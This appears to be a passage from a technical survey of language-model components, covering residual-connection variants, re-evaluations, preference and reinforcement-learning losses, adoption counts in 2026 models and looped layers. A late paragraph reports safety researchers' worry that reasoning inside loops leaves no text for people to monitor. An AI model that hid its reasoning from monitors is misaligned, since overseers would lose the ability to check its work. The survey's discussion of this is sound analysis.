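| Unconstrained mixing B, with A and C fixed | 1.660 |
| Only C, with no mixing | 1.676 |
| Only A, with no mixing | 1.678 |
| A, C and constrained mixing (mHC) | 1.659 |

The version that Zhao and colleagues built neither learned how to read from the streams nor mixed them freely, so based on these results it should have roughly tied with the baseline. In the re-evaluation, however, it did two points worse and one run failed. The moving average may have caused the harm, since the other studies did not use one.

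The case of Attention Residuals is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues say they checked their code line by line against the original formula, and they rule out a coding error. But their appendix describes two differences from the original. They divided the scores by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, and they started each w at small random values. Moonshot says w must start at exactly zero, because its tests showed that starting at zero prevents unstable training.

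These two differences largely cancel at the start. With vectors of 2,048 entries, the random values would give scores of about ±0.9, but dividing by √2,048 shrinks them to about ±0.02. The weights therefore start almost equal, much as Moonshot intended. The division also means w must grow about 45 times as large to make the same selection. This slows learning, though probably not enough to matter over 44,000 steps.

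With equal weights, a layer receives the average of the earlier outputs instead of their sum. The layer normalizes its input first, which removes this difference, so a correct implementation starts out equivalent to the plain network. Zhao and colleagues' model still ended with a loss of 2.817, compared with 2.489 for the baseline. The 0.33 gap suggests a serious problem in training, not just a lack of benefit from the method.

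One possible cause is where Zhao and colleagues applied the method. Moonshot's model takes a weighted mixture of earlier outputs before every attention and feed-forward layer, while Zhao and colleagues describe replacing only the residual connection after attention. They also define vᵢ as "the output of layer i", which could mean either what the layer adds or the whole mixture it passes on. Repeatedly averaging the mixtures would produce a very different network. Their code would settle the question, but in the paper they only promise to release it.

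### Tuning, size and training length

Zhao and colleagues did not tune either method separately, but that is not enough to explain the failures. Moonshot didn't tune separately either, and it still found gains using settings chosen for the baseline, which should favour the baseline. Zhu and colleagues also found gains while keeping the baseline's training configuration, apart from rescaling some starting weights.

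Model size doesn't explain the conflicting results either. Moonshot measured a gain at 194 million active parameters, the smallest size it tried. Zhu and colleagues found gains in both of their dense models. Their 7-billion-parameter run also had no loss spikes, while the baseline had many.

Two other differences could matter more. Moonshot tested Attention Residuals only in mixture-of-experts models, while the re-evaluation used dense ones. The successful tests also used longer training runs. Moonshot trained on more than 180 tokens per active parameter, and Zhu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens. The re-evaluation used about 19 tokens per parameter. A short run might hide a gain, but it would not make a network much worse than the baseline if the two start out equivalent.

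### Have outsiders confirmed the gains?

Several groups have now tested methods they did not invent, and these tests should find little or no gain if the developers simply exaggerated their claims. Yandex, for example, reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* that the block version of Attention Residuals lowered the loss in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. It also raised scores on a test of grade-school mathematics by 4.9 points. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares both methods with plain connections, then introduces a combination of the two.

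| Method | Tested by | Invented by the testers? | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Connections, 1 billion parameters | Zhu and colleagues | Yes | −0.030 |
| Hyper-Connections, 7 billion | Zhu and colleagues | Yes | −0.022 |
| Hyper-Connections, 15 billion | Zhang and colleagues | No | −0.018 |
| mHC, 30 billion | Zhang and colleagues | No | −0.018 |
| mHC | *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* | No | −0.027 |
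| Simplified mHC, 0.5 billion active | Moonshot | No | −0.025 |
| Attention Residuals, block version, 0.5 billion active | Moonshot | Yes | −0.026 |
| Attention Residuals, block version, 5 to 15 billion | Yandex | No | −0.017 |
| Attention Residuals | *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* | No | −0.031 |
| Attention Residuals, 1.2 billion | Zhao and colleagues | No | +0.33 |

Outside groups measured gains about as large as those the inventors reported, which is unusual among the components covered so far. Moonshot's result for mHC is especially credible because Moonshot had no reason to exaggerate the benefits of a competitor's method.

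Most of these comparisons seem to rest on single runs, and a difference of 0.02 in loss is not far above the typical variation between seeds. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the eight variants with either learned reading and writing or free mixing all had losses between 1.657 and 1.664, while the plain network and the three variants with neither had losses between 1.676 and 1.678. The twelve models would be unlikely to separate this way by chance. In their 30-billion-parameter models, mHC also raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 59.3 to 62.9.

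Not all of these groups are independent. Zhang and Qin also worked on *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* and on another variant of Hyper-Connections, so they have a stake in the general idea, though not in mHC itself.

The evidence for DeepSeek's constraint is weaker than the evidence for having several streams. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, constrained mixing did no better than leaving the streams unmixed. They also trained 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the normal learning rate to provoke instability. The mHC model's gradients spiked to almost 2 million, while those of the models without mixing stayed under control. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) points to a possible cause. Twenty rounds of division do not make the row and column sums exactly 1, and the errors can build up over many layers. DeepSeek trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with mHC anyway, so the problem is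 evidently manageable at normal learning rates.

The new connections also take time to compute. With efficient code, mHC added about 7% to training time in the widest models that Zhang and colleagues tested and 27% in the narrowest, mostly because the chip has to move four streams in and out of memory. According to Raschka, Moonshot's report on K3 gives the overhead of Attention Residuals as about 4% in training and 2% in use. If the 1.25-fold compute gain held at K3's size, the training overhead would reduce it to about 1.2-fold.

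### How much should a failed test count?

A failed test is strong evidence against a method only if the test would probably have succeeded had the method worked. Suppose someone gives a new component a 50% chance of being a real improvement. A faithful test would produce a clear failure 5% of the time if the component works and 50% of the time if it doesn't. After a failure, the chance that it works falls to:

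0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

Now suppose there is a 60% chance that the testers left out something essential. In that case, failure is equally likely (50%) whether or not the published component works. The probability of failure for a working component rises to 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.32, and the chance that it works falls only to:

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.50) ≈ 39%

If the chance of a crucial omission is 90%, the answer is 48%, so the test barely changes the estimate. These probabilities are invented, but the last case resembles that of Hyper-Connections, where experiments by two groups show that the missing parts matter. The failure of Attention Residuals deserves more weight because the test used nearly the right formula. Alone, it would have been a good reason for doubt in May 2026. The positive results from Yandex and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* now outweigh it, although neither reports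 a test in a dense model of the same size.

The failures show that these methods are harder to implement correctly than, for example, a new activation function. When a residual design was simple to build, the re-evaluation matched other results. DenseFormer, which gives each earlier layer a fixed learned weight, made no clear difference in Zhao and colleagues' test or in Moonshot's (a loss of 1.767 against 1.766).

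False rejections also lower the measured success rate. Six of the 19 changes in the 2026 re-evaluation, or 32%, showed a nominal gain. Counting Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals as successes would raise that share to 42%. However, reimplementation can also produce undeserved passes, as the altered version of Softpick shows. Re-evaluators could catch many such errors by first reproducing one of the inventors' own results. For Attention Residuals, Moonshot's smallest comparison would be enough. It used 194 million active parameters and 38.7 billion tokens, and the block version lowered the loss from 1.931 to 1.909.

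## Do new loss functions beat the old ones?

The pretraining loss has changed less than any other standard component. It is still usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 90% and 4.61 when p is 1%.

New losses are harder to test than new optimizers or network designs, which researchers can compare by their final cross-entropy. A model trained with a different loss will usually score worse on cross-entropy, and its own loss is in different units. A new loss therefore has to improve a separate measure, such as accuracy on new questions.

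### Four checks from 2017 to 2020

Metric learning trains a network to give similar images similar vectors, which is useful for image search. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs at least a set distance apart. Many later papers claimed to more than double its accuracy. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested 13 losses, plus a version of one of them that trains on selected difficult pairs. They used the same network throughout, tuned each loss automatically for 50 rounds, and then trained the network ten times with each loss's best settings. The table shows how often the image nearest to a query belonged to the same class.

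| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best loss from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend over the years as relatively flat. That is fair compared with the published claims, but the gains on cars and products are probably real, since the uncertainty in each average is under half a point. The published gains were much larger mainly because the baselines were weak. Many papers copied low scores for the old losses, and some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the pairs in each batch. Papers also compared networks of different quality and chose settings using the test images.

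A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses on four datasets. For each loss on each dataset, they tried 100 settings and retrained with the best one 50 times. They found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the "non-saturating" one from the original 2014 GAN paper. However, their results for one rival, the Wasserstein loss, look better than that conclusion suggests. The scores below measure how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

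| Loss | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The plain Wasserstein loss had a lower average on all four datasets, and only the gap on digits is small enough to be noise. But its good settings for one dataset carried over less reliably to others. Lucic and colleagues also showed that a worse loss with a large tuning budget could beat a better loss with a small one.

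Domain generalization aims to make a model work on a kind of data it has never seen, such as sketches after training on photographs and cartoons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. The study tried 20 settings for each combination of method and test domain and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best specialized method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%.

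Invariant risk minimization, one of the eight, looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every training domain. On a set of coloured digits, its advantage over ordinary training depended on which data was used to choose the settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used data from the test domain, it scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. When they used only data from the training domains, it scored 51.8%, against 52.0%. A real user has no data from the new domain, so only the second comparison shows how the method would perform in practice.

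The fourth check tested cross-entropy itself. The square loss, standard for predicting quantities, penalizes the squared distance between the network's outputs and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For outputs of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.1, with the first class correct, it is:

(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.02

In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) compared the two losses on 28 text, speech and vision tasks, with five runs each. Square loss was more accurate on 17 tasks and tied on five. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, apart from raising the learning rate and rescaling the loss for tasks with 42 or more classes, so the comparison probably favoured cross-entropy. The largest clear shortfall for square loss was with EfficientNet, an image classifier, which scored 74.6%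 with square loss and 77.0% with cross-entropy.

So cross-entropy did not become standard by winning fair tests. But these results are weak evidence about large language models, which choose among 100,000 or more tokens. The largest task in the study had 1,000 classes, and tasks of that size required rescaling the loss and sometimes training longer. Hui and Belkin also had to remove the softmax, which produces the probabilities that language models sample from to generate text.

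### Preference losses

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, again with cross-entropy, and then train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no reward model. It compares the current model π with a frozen copy, π₀, from before this stage:

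DPO loss = −ln sigmoid(β · [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The two models start out identical, so the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the bracket equals 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. DPO is itself a form of cross-entropy, applied to predicting which answer people preferred.

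Direct preference optimization (DPO) has many variants, each of which changes part of its formula. IPO uses a squared error, which trains the model toward a fixed gap between the scores of the two answers instead of an ever larger one. SimPO drops the frozen copy of the model, averages each answer's score over its length and requires a minimum margin between the two scores. KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad. ORPO combines the preference loss with fine-tuning on examples in a single stage.

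Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, running each method five times. DPO averaged 49.8% on grade-school mathematics problems. No alternative was significantly better after correction for 19 tests, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

Li concludes that changing the loss yields negligible gains, but the test was too noisy to show this. DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points, so with five runs per method and the corrected significance threshold, a method with similar variance would have needed a lead of roughly six points over DPO to be significant. ORPO led by 4.1 points and another variant by 3.9, so either could be a real improvement. A bug also caused runs of 12 of the 20 methods to end with identical training losses despite different seeds, which makes the reported spread hard to interpret.

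SimPO's poor result may come from its settings, which Li did not tune for each method. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the preferred answer meets the margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected answer's. Its tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely on average, which is an unreasonable target. Yet with the same two settings, SimPO was the best method on a 7-billion-parameter model, at 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for fine-tuning on examples.

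Much of SimPO's lead at that size came from how the model formatted its answers. The strict marking scheme accepted a correct number only in the expected format. A more lenient scheme lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raised fine-tuning's by 3.9, which shrank the gap from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* because they tuned all eight losses they compared. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter model, a GPT-4-class judge preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 91.2% of the time. The other seven losses scored between 87.2% and 92.6%, with SimPO at 91.6%.

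On harder instructions, with an 8-billion-parameter model, it did matter whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, require only that the preferred answer score higher than the rejected one, while pointwise losses push each answer's score up or down separately. All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones on every measure, a split that would occur by chance one time in 70. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which does not improve the ranking.

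The training procedure mattered more than most changes to the formula. Training in one stage, ORPO's main selling point, hurt its results. The published one-stage version won 14.8% of comparisons on a standard test of instruction following. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples first and then applied only ORPO's preference term, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

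### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning on math problems, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the loss makes the tokens in better answers more likely. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V4, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers is correct, the correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

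A slightly older version of the model usually writes these answers. The loss corrects for this by weighting each token by a ratio, its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Large ratios can destabilize training, and recent losses differ mainly in how they limit these ratios. Suppose a token in a correct answer has risen from 10% to 15%, a ratio of 1.5, and the limit is 1.3. DAPO, a modified GRPO, ignores the token, while CISPO, from MiniMax, gives it a weight of 1.3. GSPO calculates a single ratio for the whole answer.

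Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such choices, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems solved, R, after compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Separating the ceiling from the speed matters because a faster method can have a lower ceiling. In an invented example, two methods start at 30% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 6,000. The faster method leads 40% to 37.5% after 2,000 hours but trails 48% to 53% after 20,000.

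| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO | Much higher | Not the main difference |
| More precise arithmetic in the output layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main difference |
| Dividing by the standard deviation of the group, the whole batch, or not at all | Little change | Little change |
| Averaging the loss by token, answer or problem | Small; by problem was highest | Main effect |
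| Updating the model while it continues to write answers | Little change | Much faster |

CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training. Only these two changes to the loss formula in the table clearly raised final performance, though a numerical fix outside the loss also produced a large gain. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), larger batches and longer answers also raised final performance in these experiments but slowed early progress.

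The ceilings are extrapolations, since many of the comparisons ran for only about 4,000 GPU-hours. But when Khatri and colleagues applied the same method to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run with their final recipe, which included CISPO, they predicted the second half closely.

The same losses rank very differently in Li's study. CISPO scored 5.2% on the grade-school problems, far below the untrained model's 31.2%. GSPO scored 39.6%, compared with 58.0% for a loss that uses a ratio for each token. Li's implementation of CISPO seems to have failed. Li describes CISPO as a sentence-level method, whereas Khatri and colleagues give a formula with a separate weight for each token, and Li's runs produced invalid numbers. Li also used much smaller models and batches, and the GSPO score comes from an early checkpoint. Khatri and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to large training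 runs, though it still needs an independent test at a similar size.

Such tests need large sets of problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated published reasoning models with shared software and settings. A popular benchmark, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Changing only the random seed used to generate answers shifted scores on small benchmarks by 5 to 15 points, and running one model on different hardware shifted its score by up to 8.

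Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's answers. Their gains fell within the range of scores that the original model produced with different seeds. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from models that had not been trained on another model's answers, while fine-tuning on worked examples gave steadier gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations, which would cut a standard deviation of 10 points to about 3, still too much to separate two similar losses. Khatri and colleagues had far less of this noise because they measured progress on 1,000 problems with 16 answers to each.

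These results show that a gain of a few points on a 30-problem test is almost no evidence for a new loss. They concern small models from early 2025, so they don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general.

### Adding to cross-entropy

Some developers keep cross-entropy and add a second term. In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one. With one extra token, the loss is:

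−ln p(next token) − λ · ln p(token after that)

If the model gives the two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, and the weight λ is 0.3, the loss is 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.39 = 1.11. The extra prediction may train the model to plan beyond the next word. It can also speed up the finished model by letting it draft several tokens at once and then check them, so developers have a reason to keep the extra prediction even if accuracy barely improves.

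DeepSeek used multi-token prediction in DeepSeek-V3 and kept it unchanged in DeepSeek-V4, so the method has reached the level of retention. *DeepSeek-V4* justifies keeping it by saying that DeepSeek-V3 had validated it, but this is a developer's judgement of its own model, not an independent test. DeepSeek-V4 also adds a small loss that discourages the model from sending too many tokens in one text to the same experts, though it balances the experts mainly by other means. The Apertus team also changed its pretraining loss, but to reduce memorization.

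Adding a term to the old loss has an advantage over replacing it, because setting the term's weight to zero restores the old loss. Developers can therefore introduce the term cautiously and keep using cross-entropy to monitor training. But added terms can fail too. Five of the eight methods in the domain-generalization study add a penalty to ordinary training, and none gave a meaningful improvement. Replacements do better after pretraining than during it, since experiments are shorter and mistakes waste less compute. MiniMax, for example, used CISPO to train MiniMax-M1.

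The case that added loss terms survive more often than replacements therefore rests mainly on multi-token prediction and the expert-balancing loss, both of which have uses besides improving accuracy. Nobody has counted the extra terms that developers tried in pretraining and dropped, so there is no survival rate for additions to compare with the rate for replacements.

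## Which replacements do large models use in late 2026, and did tests predict them?

Gated attention was the most common recent addition to the large models whose designs companies had published by late 2026. It had shown no clear gain in the 2026 re-evaluation by Zhao and colleagues.

### The count

The count covers models with at least 100 billion parameters released in 2026. On 26 November, Raschka's gallery had cards for 52 of them. Many are new versions of an existing model, with more training but nearly the same network. The count therefore includes each base model once, in its first release, and excludes models built on a base from 2025.

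| Base model | Later releases left out |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.4 |
| Hy4-preview | Hy4 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K2.7 Code |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ember-1 |
| Ling 2.5 | Ling 2.6 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2025) | MiMo-V2.5, MiMo-V2.6-Flash-RL, Naive-N0.5-Flash |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL |
| MiniMax-M2 (2025) | MiniMax-M2.5, M2.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash |
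| Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |

This leaves 34 models from 23 developers. A component counts only if the model's card mentions it.

| Component | All 34 models | January to June (15) | July to November (19) | Developers (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 14 (41%) | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Sparse attention | 12 (35%) | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Linear-attention or Mamba hybrid | 10 (29%) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
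| Modified residual connections | 10 (29%) | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| QK-Norm | At least 9 (26%) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Looped layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models behind each number are:

| Component | Models |
|---|---|
| Gated attention | Trinity Large, Qwen3.5, Laguna S 2.1, Solar Open 2, Kimi K3, Ling 3.0 Flash, Hy4-preview, Step-5, Ling 3.1 Flash, Muse Spark Open, Reflection Beam, ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Inkling 2 Small, Marin Mochi |
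| Sparse attention | GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4-preview, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Step-5, Mistral Large 4, LongCat-2.5, ERNIE 5.5 Flash |
| Linear or Mamba hybrid | Ling 2.5, Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 Super, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Solar Open 2, Kimi K3, Ling 3.0 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash, Ling 3.1 Flash |
| Modified residual connections | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Motif 3 Beta, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4-preview, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Inkling 2 Small, ERNIE 5.5 Flash |
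| QK-Norm | Trinity Large, Hy3-preview, MiniMax-M3, Inkling, Laguna S 2.1, Step-5, Muse Spark Open, Reflection Beam, ERNIE 5.5 Flash |

Five model cards list none of these components, and all five are for models released before June. The card for every model released since July lists at least one.

Some of these numbers depend on definitions. Sparse attention means the model learns which tokens to select, so sliding windows don't count. The residual row includes networks with several residual streams and those with Attention Residuals. Including Muse Spark Open and Reflection Beam, which only scale or gate the ordinary residual path, would raise that row's count to 12. GLM-5.4 loops some of its layers, but it looks like a derivative of GLM-5 because it has the same 78 distinct layers and is almost the same size. Counting it separately would make the looped share 1 of 35.

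The QK-Norm figure is too low. DeepSeek's report says that DeepSeek-V4 normalizes queries and keys, but neither V4 card mentions this, so the true number is at least 11. Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* explains that the diagrams leave out many implementation choices.

### How far the sample can be trusted

Raschka draws a diagram when working through a new model report, so the gallery favours well-documented models and probably those with new design features. A plain Llama-style model released with a two-page announcement is less likely to appear. The shares above are therefore probably higher than the shares among all large open models.

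New entries can also change the shares. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* gives a later list of the gallery's models by attention type, which adds the large models Hy4-flash, GigaChat 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Two of these use sparse attention and one uses linear attention, which would make the shares 14 of 37 for sparse and 11 of 37 for linear.

The developers also copy each other. Of the 12 sparse models, five come from other companies but use DeepSeek's method for selecting tokens, and three are DeepSeek's own. Five of the ten linear hybrids use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, and four of those come from other companies. Because of this copying, the use of sparse attention by nine developers is much weaker evidence than nine separate decisions based on separate experiments would be.

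The largest gap is the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to which these shares can't be extended.

### A backtest of the 2021 re-evaluation

Five years after the 2021 re-evaluation, its results can be compared with what developers adopted. The table groups the most relevant of the 51 variants it tested. The baseline's final loss was 1.838.

| Change | Final loss in 2021 | Prediction from the test | Large models in late 2026 |
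|---|---|---|---|
| Gated feed-forward layers | 1.789 to 1.814 | Success | Standard |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | Success | Standard |
| Mixture of experts | 1.758 and 1.785 | Success, if memory allows | All 34 |
| Synthesizer, best two versions | 1.828 | Success | On no card |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821, but 36% slower | Failure on speed | On no card |
| ReZero and Fixup | 1.939 and 2.067 | Failure | On no card |
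| Convolutions instead of attention | 1.989 and 2.047 | Failure | On no card as a full replacement |
| Weighted residual connections | 1.874 | Failure | Related designs in 10 of 34 |
| Sharing layers | 1.929 to 2.385 | Failure | Returning in looped models |

Both ideas that lowered the loss in the test at equal parameters, operations and speed became standard, though some models have since modified them. Kimi K3, for instance, caps SwiGLU. The test may have contributed to their adoption, because the people who ran it worked at Google, and Google's PaLM was among the first large models to use SwiGLU.

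The correct predictions of failure are less impressive because most proposals fail. Someone who predicted in 2021 that all 51 variants would disappear would also have been right about most of them. A test is useful if it identifies the exceptions, and this one had mixed results. Three ideas that did well in it lasted, counting mixture of experts, but the Synthesizer, which came from the same codebase, also did well and did not catch on.

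Its two misses came from testing early versions. Transparent attention, the weighted residual design of 2021, learned how to combine the outputs of the encoder's layers. Narang and colleagues found that it scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE after pretraining, against 71.7 for the baseline. Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals also learn how to combine layers, but in quite different ways. Their later success is consistent with that result, but it shows that the failure of one version was poor evidence against the whole idea.

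Convolutions mix each token with its neighbours using learned weights. They failed as a replacement for attention in 2021, but in 2026 Inkling, Inkling 2 Small and Marin Mochi use very short convolutions alongside attention, and Solar Open 2 uses them inside its linear layers.

It is too early to properly judge how well the 2026 re-evaluation predicted adoption, and many of the 34 models were already in development when it appeared. So far, its results are a poor match for what these models use. No model card mentions Softpick or HybridNorm, which had the two largest gains at 1.2 billion parameters. Gated attention showed no clear gain but is in 14 models, and the residual designs that failed in the re-evaluation are in ten. The successful replacements that large models do use are QK-Norm and the sandwich layout.

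### The return of looped layers

A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers more than once, with the same weights each time. The Universal Transformer, which failed testing in 2021, did this with a single block. Three models released in October and November 2026 repeat a stack of layers in the middle of the network.

| Model | Parameters | Distinct layers | Looped part | Layers applied per token |
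|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's looped model | 4 billion | 36 | Middle 20, twice | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 24 | Middle 12, three times | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | About 750 billion | 78 | Layers 27 to 54, twice | 106 |

Looping saves memory for weights but doesn't save computation. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026 that runs 22 layers twice and needs about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers. It also has to store separate keys and values for each pass, because the token's vector has changed by the time it reaches a layer again. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the keys and values between passes, which halved the memory needed to store them but made the model worse. As a compromise, each layer in GLM-5.4 reuses on the second pass the keys and values selected on the first, and adds a window of 128 recent tokens.

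The 2021 test did not compare looped and ordinary networks of equal size. The network that shared one block across all layers had 65 million parameters and the baseline had 223 million, though both used the same number of operations. The Universal Transformer had 84 million parameters and needed almost four times as many operations as the baseline. The test therefore showed that looping can't make up for losing most of a network's parameters.

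Designers can avoid that loss by combining loops with mixture of experts, because loops add computation without extra parameters, while experts add parameters with little extra computation. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, did this in models with up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings. It ran the middle half of the layers twice, narrowed the network to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the parameter count. It also kept the memory for keys and values about equal. According to its fitted curves, the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

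Model size can also affect whether looping helps. In a 2025 test of Mixture-of-Recursions, a looped design that chooses the number of passes separately for each token, the ordinary transformer did best at 135 million parameters. In larger models, the looped design caught up and often did better. The 2021 networks were close to 135 million parameters.

In another 2025 study that Raschka covers, looping barely changed how much information a network of fixed size could memorize, but it improved the network's answers to multi-step mathematics problems. Developers care much more about such problems now than in 2021, when the tests covered summarization, translation and factual questions.

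Looping looks more promising after these results than it did after the 2021 test, but it has not yet proved lasting. The three releases are only weeks old, and only one has more than 100 billion parameters. Nanbeige's next model, which has 33 billion parameters, dropped looping and uses 52 distinct layers. Nanbeige's developers had found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting a finished one, which is a reason for caution about GLM-5.4 if it started from GLM-5.

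The most important looped model may be OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is closed. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that part of Astra uses looped layers, but OpenAI has not published the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would fit either a modest loop or more layers. Kahn also cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Large looped models are unlikely to save that much, given that SMELT found savings of 6.8% to 18% after matching compute, parameters and memory.

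Some safety researchers object that reasoning inside a loop leaves no text for people to monitor. Several worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Raschka thinks looping contributes little to the problem, since a looped model can still write out its reasoning. OpenAI's documentation reports that Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because it is shorter and less informative, but this doesn't show that loops are the cause. Two passes through the loop allow little more hidden reasoning than a deeper ordinary network would, but the concern becomes much stronger if later models use dozens.

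### What the lasting changes have in common

Developers adopted RMSNorm and SwiGLU early partly because trying them carries little risk. Each changes a few lines of code and leaves the rest of the network as it was. Ease of replacement can't explain the changes of 2026, because developers adopted sparse attention, Kimi Delta Attention and the use of multiple residual streams even though all three need new software.

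Lower running costs better explain those attention changes. Kimi K2.6, with one trillion parameters, stores 68.6 kibibytes of keys and values for each token. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters but stores only 27, because most of its layers use linear attention. For a text of a million tokens, K2.6 needs about 69 gibibytes per user and K3 needs about 27. A company pays for this memory every time someone uses the model, so it may adopt a change that saves memory even if the loss stays the same. Re-evaluations that measure only loss or accuracy don't measure this saving.

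Large models probably use QK-Norm and gated attention because they make training more stable, though the public evidence is thin. Raschka's *QK-Norm* describes the method as a way to keep training stable that became a default, after which developers began to adjust its details. The best comparison Raschka found, from the open model OLMo 2, also changed the position of the normalization layers, so it can't separate the two effects. Cohere left QK-Norm out of its small Tiny Aya model because of problems with long texts.

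Some ideas do well because they suit existing chips and software, which Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery" in 2020. An example from the 2021 test is product key memory, in which each token retrieves a few entries from a very large table. It lowered the loss to 1.798, better than RMSNorm, but ran at 0.25 steps per second compared with 3.50 for the baseline. Narang and colleagues blame its enormous operation count on an inefficient implementation in their software, so rejecting it for its speed would have had little to do with the idea itself.

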